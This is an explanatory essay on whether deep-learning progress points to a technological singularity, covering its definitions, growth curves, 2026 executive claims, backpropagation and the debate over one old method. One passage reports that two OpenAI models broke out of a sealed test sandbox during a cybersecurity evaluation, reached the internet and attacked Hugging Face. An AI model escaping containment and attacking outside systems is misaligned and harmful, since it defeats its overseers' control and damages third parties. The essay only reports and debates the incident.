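# Does deep-learning progress since the 2010s show that a technological singularity is near?

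## What "the singularity is near" claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history after which machines drive progress faster than people can predict or control it. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a similar idea in the 1950s, and for decades afterwards it interested mainly science-fiction writers and futurists. Company executives took it up in the 2020s, and AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude improved so quickly that in 2026 the leaders of several AI companies said the singularity had begun. Nearly all of that improvement came from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which has dominated AI research since about 2012. People mean different things by "singularity", so whether this progress is evidence that one is coming depends first on the definition.

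A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. One common rule replaces negative sums with zero. If a unit using this rule receives 2 and 3, and its weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so it passes on 0. If the second weight were 1 instead, it would pass on 4. The network's output for a given input therefore depends on its weights, and a large language model has billions of them.

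Training sets a network's weights automatically, starting from random values. The training program runs the network on an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and compares the network's prediction with the right answer. A procedure called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with more examples until the predictions are good. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Developers normally freeze the weights when training ends, so a chatbot does not keep learning while in use.

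### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity, as 1/x does at x = 0. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the technological term to this usage, with the rate of progress as the function.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the idea without using the word "singularity". He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that it would leave human intelligence far behind. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calls this perhaps the best-known form of the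 hypothesis. The weak point is Good's certainty that this mechanism would produce an explosion, since progress could slow down instead if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which forecasts stop working. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quotes his 1993 description of "the point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge kept Good's mechanism, expecting intelligence greater than ours to create still more intelligent entities at a quickening pace. He thought the trigger would probably come as a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved" (quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*).

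The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity" with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He extends long exponential trends in technology, especially computing, into the future. In his version, people merge with the machines and multiply their own intelligence "a billion fold", a phrase quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He has kept to this view, and in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) he describes putting language inside machines as "a way of us expanding who we are".

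The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that these ideas are hard to reconcile. Kurzweil's curves continue smoothly after superhuman machines arrive, whereas Good expected progress to speed up sharply at that point. And if someone can date and describe the merger of people and machines, prediction has not failed in the way Vinge expected. A person can therefore accept one meaning and reject the other two, and evidence for steady exponential trends, which is most of what Kurzweil offers, gives little support to Good's idea.

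### A quantity, its growth and a discontinuity

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, follows a 2012 volume edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues in defining a singularity hypothesis as the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

In the version of the singularity hypothesis that Thorstad examines, the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents. It grows through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors and each round makes the next more productive. This growth has to last until machines are far more intelligent than people. David Chalmers, a philosopher who defended the hypothesis in 2010, considered a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The discontinuity is the point after which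 our fate depends largely on how we interact with such machines. Thorstad rejects the hypothesis because he thinks its growth assumption has too little support.

"Accelerating growth" can refer to absolute or percentage gains. If a quantity goes from 1 to 2 to 4 in successive years, the yearly gain rises from 1 to 2, but the percentage gain is 100 percent both times. Exponential growth therefore accelerates in absolute terms but stays constant in percentage terms. Hyperbolic growth accelerates in both, since its percentage growth rises as the quantity gets larger, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The table shows four made-up quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 in year 5.

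| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 10) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 3.6 | infinite |
| 30 | 7 | 64 | 9.4 | no value |

With t as the year, the formulas are 1 + 0.2t for the linear column, 2^(t/5) for the exponential, 10/(1 + 9 × (4/9)^(t/5)) for the logistic and 10/(10 − t) for the hyperbolic. The hyperbola takes five years to double the first time, two and a half the second and one and a quarter the third. If the doubling times keep halving forever, they add up to ten years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbola that fits past data must stop fitting before the date at which it becomes infinite, but the mathematics doesn't show when.

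In year 3 the four values lie between 1.4 and 1.6, so anyone with slightly noisy measurements could not tell which curve they were on. The exponential and logistic columns stay within 0.4 of each other for the whole first decade, although the logistic curve will never pass 10 and the exponential has no limit. Fast growth up to today is therefore compatible with several very different futures.

Exponential growth also varies in speed more than everyday use of the word suggests. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty. Neither looks much like an explosion, so most authors who model one use hyperbolic growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

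World population shows how extrapolating past growth can fail. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model under which it would become infinite by 2026. It is now 2026, and there are a little over 8 billion people. The 2019 United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the total leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Von Foerster's curve described the past well enough, but he and his colleagues were wrong to assume that the growth would last.

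### Five claims under one phrase

Someone who points to recent AI and says that the singularity is near may be making any of five claims: that AI is progressing fast, that artificial general intelligence is near, that transformative AI is near, that machines are about to automate AI research, or that a singularity in one of the senses above is near. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

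Fast progress is the easiest claim to establish because it takes repeated measurements on the same scale. Some popular evidence doesn't meet even this requirement. In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam cites figures that Forbes compiled on release dates: Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model, then 73, and the gap averaged roughly 60 days across 2026. But companies decide what counts as a new version, partly for marketing reasons, so shorter gaps don't necessarily mean larger gains. Scores on a fixed set of tasks are better evidence, though even a perfect record of past scores would not show which column of the table AI is in.

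Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. This definition is loose enough that people disagree about whether AGI already exists. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived, while Live Science, later that year, still described it as a future system with human-level reasoning across any discipline. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in February 2025 that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AGI could come as early as 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers considered such talk marketing. To support the claim that AGI is near, a forecaster would have to fix a definition in advance, test systems on the full range of work it covers, including problems unlike anything in their training, and give a reason to expect the remaining gaps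 to close soon.

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, with or without a singularity. Evidence for it has to come from outside the laboratory, in output, productivity and the pace of invention. Narrower systems could bring it about without AGI if they were useful enough, or it could lag AGI by some years if firms were slow to adopt the technology. Kahn reports some early signs from the payments company Stripe. Incorporations through its Atlas service more than doubled from January 2026, new sign-ups rose 50 percent year over year, and the median new business in its 2026 cohort earned 50 percent more than the 2025 cohort had at the same stage. These numbers are striking for one company's customers but far short of an industrial revolution. A separate analysis of US census data in the same article found a 20 percent rise in one-person firms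 since 2025, while the formation of larger ones stayed about flat.

The claim that machines are about to automate AI research concerns a single occupation. An outsider would want to know how much of that work AI systems can do unaided, including choosing problems and judging results as well as writing code. AI companies publish their own figures on this. It would also matter whether automation makes models improve faster, because a company could automate most of its coding and still have to wait for experiments to finish.

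A singularity in Good's sense needs all of that, and automated research must also speed up the next round of automated research and keep doing so while capability grows by several orders of magnitude. Otherwise, automation gives progress one large boost, and growth settles into a faster exponential or an S-curve. The most direct evidence would be a growth rate that keeps rising while the supply of chips and human researchers stays fixed. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), an opinion column in The Business Times, offers a first hint of this. It relays an estimate by the research organisation METR that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year before, because AI was helping to build them. One such increase at one company is compatible with every accelerating curve in the table. For Vinge's sense, the evidence would be that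 informed forecasts have begun to fail. For Kurzweil's, it would be signs that people and machines are merging, which almost none of the recent announcements mention.

### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

Altman (2025) opens *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay published on 10 June, with the claim "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. The rest of the essay is more guarded. According to Shivam, Altman described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and explicitly distinguished this from an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. In the summary by fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, AI improves research, research yields better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. This extends Good's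 loop to physical production. The pace is closer to Kurzweil's trend lines, because Altman expected the change to come gradually, with each new capability soon seeming routine.

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity", and posted much the same on 22 July. He did not define the term either time. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. He placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" and, in Shivam's account, described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Shivam dates the remark to 20 May, after Google's I/O conference, and Kahn attributes it to a Stanford University podcast. On a plain reading, Hassabis was saying that a singularity is near, while Musk was saying that it is already here.

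Altman joined them on 25 July, when he said on the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He added that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in influenced how people responded to his remark.

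James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman and took the breach as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group disagreed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said a singularity would involve both losing control of an AI and an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The models had been pursuing a task that people gave them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, told Live Science that the incident was the result of incompetence and a badly built sandbox. Jackson and Crowcroft are probably right about the incident, but their replies don't affect Good's argument, because a machine with no goals of its own could still start an intelligence explosion if it designed better machines at its owners' request.

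Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Business Insider, in comments that Shivam relays, that he did not believe the threshold had been met and doubted that Altman believed it either. He pointed to Altman's recent statement that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Russell is using "singularity" in Good's sense, and in that sense his objection is hard to answer, because a loop in which AI designs AI cannot already be running if Altman expects a significant part of it in 2028. Altman could reply that he means a gradual process with no single threshold, which would make his statement true but much weaker.

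Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

Bostrom gave two answers that are in some tension. He compared the moment to a fall into a black hole. Whoever crosses the event horizon is cut off from the rest of the universe for good, yet to them "everything still seems the same as before", as quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* This is close to what Vinge meant. If Bostrom is right, nobody inside can confirm or refute Altman's statement. People can check his other answer, which is that current systems show only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement because they lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skill after training has ended.

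In August the founders of Stripe, Patrick and John Collison, told investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, though they conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". On 17 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lectured on the subject at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. His text, in *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026), is the fullest case that any of these speakers has made. He quotes Vinge and takes the singularity to be the point at which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. As evidence, he says that AI systems have proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, that researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates, and that AI can increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely.

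These examples show AI contributing to research at the frontier, but they don't show that science as a whole has sped up, which Clark expects "in the coming years". He also dropped the harder half of Vinge's idea, that our models will fail. He offered the IMF an economic scenario, which he could not have done if his models had failed. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) describes the scenario as an extreme case modelled by Anthropic's economists, with US output rising from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, or roughly 9 percent a year over four years. That would be an astonishing boom, and if it lasted it would count as transformative AI, but the growth would still be an ordinary exponential.

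In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Claude. Musk wrote on 22 November that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" and welcomed his readers to the singularity, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. This time he had a criterion, the arrival of an intelligence greater than ours, which Vinge considered the trigger. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, responded to the same announcement with a forecast about automation. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him as saying that models will clearly be intelligent enough "to automate all of AI research", which is the closest of all these statements to Good's. He also doubted that humanity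 could keep control of unconstrained self-improvement. Both men were relying on a result that nobody had yet checked when *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reported on it on 23 November.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk the same day. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his complaint that there is still no "level-5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots cannot match what an eight-year-old can do without being taught. One reader objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun's examples are evidence against Musk's claim that AI is superhuman in every domain. They are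 weaker evidence against Wang's claim, since a system that could do only AI research might still start Good's loop.

Altman spoke again in early December at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, as reported in Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He said progress had accelerated sharply during 2026 and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027. By the end of 2027, he said, people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed". He called this a renaissance, but the word "singularity" does not appear in the report.

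## The argument that recent AI rests on one old method

The AI systems behind these announcements all learn through backpropagation, which researchers worked out between 1970 and 1986. Some sceptics infer from its age that the method must be close to its limits. Others conclude only that success with such an old method is weak evidence for or against a coming singularity. Knowing what backpropagation does and how much of modern AI it accounts for helps in judging either argument.

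### Backpropagation with two weights

For example, a network might have just two weights in a row, both 0.5. Given an input of 1, it multiplies the input by the first weight to get a middle value of 0.5, then multiplies that by the second weight to get an output of 0.25. (Every number here is positive, so the rule that replaces negative sums with zero changes nothing.) If the right answer is 1, the output is 0.75 too low, and the training program has to calculate how to change each weight.

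It needs a single number for the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made the procedure popular, used half the squared difference between output and target. In this case that is ½ × 0.75², or about 0.281. The program then calculates a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. It starts at the output and works backwards:

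1. The error changes with the output at a rate of output minus target, 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The minus sign means that a higher output would reduce the error.
2. The second weight multiplies a middle value of 0.5, so its gradient is −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375.
3. The middle value affects the output through the second weight, which is 0.5. The error therefore changes with the middle value at a rate of −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375.
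4. The first weight multiplies an input of 1, so its gradient is −0.375 × 1 = −0.375.

The program now moves each weight against its gradient, by the learning rate times the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.5, each weight rises by 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875, to 0.6875. The network's output is now 0.6875 × 0.6875, or about 0.47, and the error has fallen by about half, to 0.139. A second step brings the output to about 0.75, and a third to about 0.95.

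A cruder way to find a gradient is to change a weight slightly and run the network again. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the error by about 0.0037, which matches a gradient of −0.375. But this takes an extra run for every weight, so a network with a billion weights would need a billion runs for one small adjustment. Backpropagation finds all the gradients in a single backward pass, because the calculation for each layer reuses results from the layer above, as step 4 reused the result of step 3. A commenter on *Brains and backprop*, a 2018 forum post about how far AI is from human level, describes backpropagation as only an efficient way to calculate gradients.

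Backpropagation can also fail in deep networks. In a chain of ten weights, all 0.5, the error signal halves nine times on its way back to the first weight and arrives at 1/512 of its original size. The early layers then hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in 1991, and researchers later invented several ways around it.

Even so, the 1986 results were impressive for such small networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that networks without trainable middle layers cannot do certain simple tasks, and this had put most researchers off neural networks. Rumelhart and colleagues chose one such task, deciding whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical. Their network solved it with two middle units after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. They then trained a larger network on 100 of the 104 facts in two family trees, one English and one Italian,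 such as who Colin's aunts are. It got the other four right. Some of its middle units had come to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, although the input stated neither. The main attraction of deep learning is still that networks work out useful features for themselves, and this network already did so in 1986 with a hundred examples.

### From an old method to two conclusions

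James Somers, a writer and programmer, made the sceptical case in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017). "AI today is deep learning, and deep learning is backprop," he wrote, adding that backpropagation was more than 30 years old. Most of the progress since 2012 looked like tinkering to him. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on backpropagation, told him that most conferences consisted of "minor variations". Somers suggested that researchers might already have got nearly everything they could out of the method, in which case AI might be heading for a plateau.

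He gave good examples of its limits. Changing one pixel could make a network misread an image. A program that correctly captioned a photograph of doughnuts captioned one of a girl brushing her teeth "The boy is holding a baseball bat". A network might need 40 million pictures of hot dogs to learn what a two-year-old learns from one.

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at UCLA, was developing a related argument at about the same time. He describes a neural network as a function fitted to data, like the curve a student draws through measurements in a physics lab, but with vastly more inputs. Researchers had known for decades that such functions could represent almost any relationship. He attributes their later success partly to improvements in data, computers and fitting techniques. Researchers had also discovered that some tasks, including object recognition, correspond to functions simple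 enough to fit.

Darwiche also argued that people had lowered the standard for success. Early machine translation served government intelligence, where a mistake could cause a political crisis, so researchers measured how far a system fell short of perfect. Someone reading a foreign web page needs only the gist, and so in effect judges a system by how much better it is than nothing. He concluded that the recent successes were more informative about the tasks than about neural networks.

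Somers and Darwiche share two premises. Nearly every recent advance in AI has come from deep learning, and deep learning depends on a training method that is decades old. What they do with these premises is quite different. The exhaustion version of the argument, which Somers raised as a possibility, continues like this:

- Researchers have already extracted most of what this method can deliver.
- Therefore progress will level off until somebody finds a new method.

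The no-new-ideas version is closer to Darwiche:

- When an old method succeeds on new tasks, this shows that the tasks suited the method. It doesn't show that discovery is speeding up.
- A singularity requires discovery to speed up.
- Therefore the record of deep learning is not evidence that a singularity is near.

Continued progress counts against the exhaustion version because that version makes a prediction. The no-new-ideas version only disputes an inference and doesn't predict anything about AI, so after another twenty years of improvement, a defender could still say that each success came from the same old method. People who say "it's all just backprop" often don't specify which version they mean, so they can easily retreat from the first to the second when a new system does well.

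Darwiche also noted that recent AI does not all rest on one method. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, combined two neural networks with methods for searching through possible moves and for learning from games against itself. Those methods were also old, with some techniques dating back about 50 years.

### How old the ingredients are

People who date the architecture of today's AI to the 1980s confuse the layout of a network with the procedure that trains it. The table gives approximate dates for the main ingredients.

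| Ingredient | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970–1986 | Calculates how each weight affects the error |
| Convolutional networks | 1980s | Apply the same few weights to every part of an image |
| LSTM (long short-term memory) | 1997 | Carries information and error signals across long sequences |
| Attention | 2014 | Lets a network draw on the most relevant words in a text |
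| Transformer | 2017 | Uses attention to process all the words of a passage at once |
| Training on human feedback | 2017, in chatbots from 2022 | Rewards answers that people prefer |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 2024 onwards, for large language models | Rewards answers that a program can verify |

Backpropagation is given different dates because several people discovered it. Seppo Linnainmaa published the core calculation in a 1970 master's thesis about rounding errors. Paul Werbos discovered it independently, included it in his 1974 doctoral thesis and applied it to neural networks in 1982. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that David Parker and Yann LeCun had found their own variants.

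The transformer is a much more recent invention, and it changed what the old training method could do. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and cannot begin a step until it has finished the one before. This makes poor use of graphics chips, which are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once. A transformer works out, for every word in a passage, which other words are relevant to it, and during training it does this for all the words in parallel. Google researchers introduced it to improve machine translation, and their original model had about 100 million weights. Because the design used the chips efficiently, developers could train far larger models on far more text.

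The last two rows changed the goal of training. In a common form of training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. With checkable answers, the model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program tests the results, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Backpropagation still calculates the gradients in both cases, but the model no longer just imitates text that somebody wrote, so in principle it can find solutions that no person has written down. *Brains and backprop* observed in 2018 that most deep-learning research already looked for better quantities to minimise and kept the same algorithm for minimising them.

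"One old method" therefore describes the training procedure accurately, but not the transformer. How much each innovation contributed has to be measured, and a list of dates can't settle it and can even mislead. Bram Cohen, in *There's Only One Idea In AI*, also holds that the field has had a single idea, but he picks a different one, which is to have each unit apply a simple rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero, so that the error signal isn't lost as it passes back through many layers. He thinks somebody could have published this in 1995 and advanced AI by decades. Kunihiko Fukushima had already used that rule in 1969, but it took another 42 years, until 2011, for Xavier Glorot and colleagues to show that it worked better than the rules then in wide use. Dating an idea by its first publication leaves out the work of finding out that it matters, which is a large part of research.

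### Does the age of the method matter?

The age of an idea doesn't limit what people can do with it. Hinton and two students used backpropagation to win an image-recognition contest in 2012, when the method was 26 years old, counting from 1986. A sceptic in 2011 could have predicted more modest results based on the previous 25 years. Somers, who knew this history well, attributed the long wait to the slow growth of computing power. If he was right, the method's age is a poor guide to how much of its potential remains unused.

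In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further and treats reliance on one general method as a strength. Looking back over 70 years of AI, he saw researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a system. This was satisfying and helped for a while, but the gains then stopped, and a general method that could use much more computation overtook it. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then beat those methods. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced features designed by hand.

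If Sutton is right, methods that depend on human insight into a particular problem plateau, while two methods, learning and search, "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computing power. This is nearly the opposite of the exhaustion version of the argument.

Sutton's bitter lesson is still a generalisation from a handful of fields, chosen after the results were known. Chess, Go and speech recognition all have clear measures of success, which makes it easy to turn computation into improvement. Much human work lacks such measures. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's insight "keeps winning" but asks within what range of problems it holds. He suspects that problems outside that range might yield a new and different bitter lesson. Sutton's essay gives no way to identify the range in advance.

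Darwiche, by contrast, warned that neural networks might follow the path of expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. In the 1980s AI researchers were excited about these programs, and some people claimed that they outdid doctors at diagnosis. Researchers then found that the approach could handle far fewer applications than they had hoped, and funding and interest collapsed in what became known as an AI winter. Darwiche said that neural networks' progress had not yet lasted long enough to tell whether the same would happen to them. The parallel is weaker than it looks, though. People had to write an expert system's rules by hand, so a faster computer did little to improve one, and Sutton would expect such a method to stall. A neural network gets its equivalent of rules from training, and more computation and data can make it better.

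These points still don't show that a singularity is near, and a defender of the no-new-ideas version of the argument could accept everything in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton gives the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason for the pattern he describes. If that is what drives AI, progress depends on how quickly people build cheaper and larger computers, and it resembles Kurzweil's smooth trends more than Good's intelligence explosion.

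The harder problem for that version is that some people in AI take the claimed lack of big ideas since the 1980s as grounds for expecting powerful AI soon. One commenter on *Brains and backprop* imagined giving 20 good graduate students from 1990 the computers, software tools, data and budget of 2017, but none of its AI research. The commenter thought it "pretty plausible" that within three years they would come close to the best results of 2017 in the main branches of machine learning, missing plenty of clever tricks but finding the most important ones. This is one of the strongest statements of the no-new-ideas premise, though it is a guess that nobody can test. Yet by another participant's recollection, the same person said that superintelligent AI was plausibly "zero or one" theoretical insights away. A shortage of deep ideas would not prevent such AI if the remaining work is mostly engineering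 and computing power.

On the no-new-ideas version, deep learning has merely been succeeding at new tasks. The argument shows that success at captioning photographs or playing Go is not in itself evidence of accelerating discovery. But it can't show that acceleration is far off, because AI research is itself a task. If the old method turned out to suit it too, Good's loop could start without anyone having replaced backpropagation.

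### The plateau that Somers suggested

In an article published on 29 September 2017, Somers recommended looking for the next big thing among ideas that didn't really work yet. One was Hinton's "capsules", which grouped artificial neurons into something like the columns of the brain's cortex and had not yet improved performance much. Another was an algorithm by the MIT researcher Eyal Dechter that built up a library of reusable program parts as it explored a new subject. Dechter's adviser, Joshua Tenenbaum, thought such work might take "another couple decades" to succeed. The next big thing turned out to be the transformer, which Google researchers had released that June and which was not among Somers's candidates.

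The plateau did not arrive. In *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, a New Yorker article, Somers (2025) called his change from sceptic to daily user a swift conversion. He wrote that AI models now let him do in an evening programming work that used to take a month. His example of machine vision in 2017 had been the girl with the toothbrush, but now it was a friend who photographed a maze of pipes in a playground utility shed and asked ChatGPT how to turn on the sprinkler. The model recognised an irrigation system and suggested the yellow valve near the bottom, which worked.

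These are one person's anecdotes, and Somers discloses that his employer, a trading firm, has investments in AI companies. But many others changed their minds too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 2018 that Google Translate and similar programs lacked understanding. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he told Somers that what such systems could do "would have been inconceivable even only ten years ago".

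Somers changed his view only partly. Amodei had been predicting AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" by 2027, and Somers called that timeline "science-fictional" because models weren't improving fast enough. A person can consistently think the exhaustion version of the argument was wrong in 2017 and still doubt that explosive progress is under way.

Somers's earlier article raised the plateau only as a question and gave no date for it. A defender could also say that the article was right about the method as it then stood. Progress might have slowed if researchers had kept to convolutional networks and LSTMs, and the transformer was the new idea that prevented this. This defense has some merit, but if the transformer is a new idea, then AI since 2017 does not rest on one old method, and the argument's starting premise is false. If the transformer is only a variation on backpropagation, then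 the method had much more potential in 2017 than Somers suspected.

### Evidence that would decide each version

The exhaustion version would gain support if performance on hard, fixed tests levelled off while developers kept adding computing power and data. The evidence would be stronger still if a system trained in some other way then overtook the leading models. A slowdown caused by a shortage of chips, electricity or money would tell us little about backpropagation. Nine years of progress since 2017 count heavily against the claim that the method was nearly exhausted then, but they don't rule out a limit it hasn't yet reached.

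*Brains and backprop* proposed a more indirect test, which is to find out whether the human brain uses backpropagation. If it does, evolution and computer scientists have converged on the same solution, so human-level AI is probably a matter of engineering and, according to the post, near. If evolution could have produced backpropagation but produced something else instead, a better algorithm probably exists, since the brain runs on about as much power as a laptop and learns from far fewer examples than deep-learning systems do. In that case, the post concludes, human-level AI is far away. If evolution had no way to produce backpropagation, the comparison isn't evidence either way.

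This was an ingenious proposal in 2018, when there was less direct evidence. But even if the brain uses a better algorithm, the worse one might still reach human level. A machine can make up for inefficient learning with more data than any person could read in a lifetime, and as Cohen points out, developers can copy whatever one machine has learned to others at no cost. Commenters on the post also objected that how a system represents knowledge might matter more than how it learns. Still, the gap between people and machines in learning from few examples is probably the best remaining support for the idea that something important is missing.

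Rising scores alone can't refute the version of the argument that says recent AI has no new ideas. One way to test it is to check whether success on one task extends to similar tasks. If each success depends on how well a particular task suits the method, systems should fail at some tasks that closely resemble ones they do well. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes this pattern in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. One of her examples is an arithmetic problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, regardless of the kiwis' size. In 2025 researchers at Apple reported that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this.

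That finding fits the no-new-ideas version, but it describes the models of its time, and developers can train later ones to ignore such distractions. A better test would have sceptics pick the tasks before anyone trains on them, then check whether failures keep appearing in new places. If the method succeeded at nearly everything they chose, "the task suited the method" would no longer explain its success. Darwiche asked for strict standards as well as new tasks, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers partly supplies those standards, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. His doubt has the most force for tasks that still lack such a check, such as deciding which research question is worth pursuing.

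The other approach is to measure discovery directly. An AI system that invented something as important as the transformer would be a clear counterexample to the claim that deep learning only applies old ideas to new tasks. But a single discovery would not show whether discoveries were coming faster.

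## How much of the progress came from computing power, data and new ideas

A new AI model can outperform an older one because its developers used more computing power, better data or a better method. Researchers combine these gains in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If a new method reaches the same performance with half as many operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, and a training run of a given size provides twice as much effective compute as before.

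If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year. After two years it is 225 times larger, though developers use only 25 times as many operations. Because the two factors multiply, researchers usually divide the credit on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, computing power accounts for 59 percent of the growth in this example and efficiency for 41 percent.

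Outsiders have better estimates of the growth in training compute than of the gains in algorithmic efficiency. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year. The report estimates that efficiency has grown 2x to 6x a year, and other estimates are much higher. The term "algorithmic efficiency" is a little misleading, since it normally includes improvements in the training data.

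### Why the estimates run from 3x to 60x a year

The most direct method is to train old and new models to the same standard and compare the compute they need. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. By 2019 a network needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the program with which Hinton and two students won the 2012 contest, a gain of about 1.7x a year. Hernandez and Brown also said in advance that gains of only about 2x every five years would indicate a slowdown.

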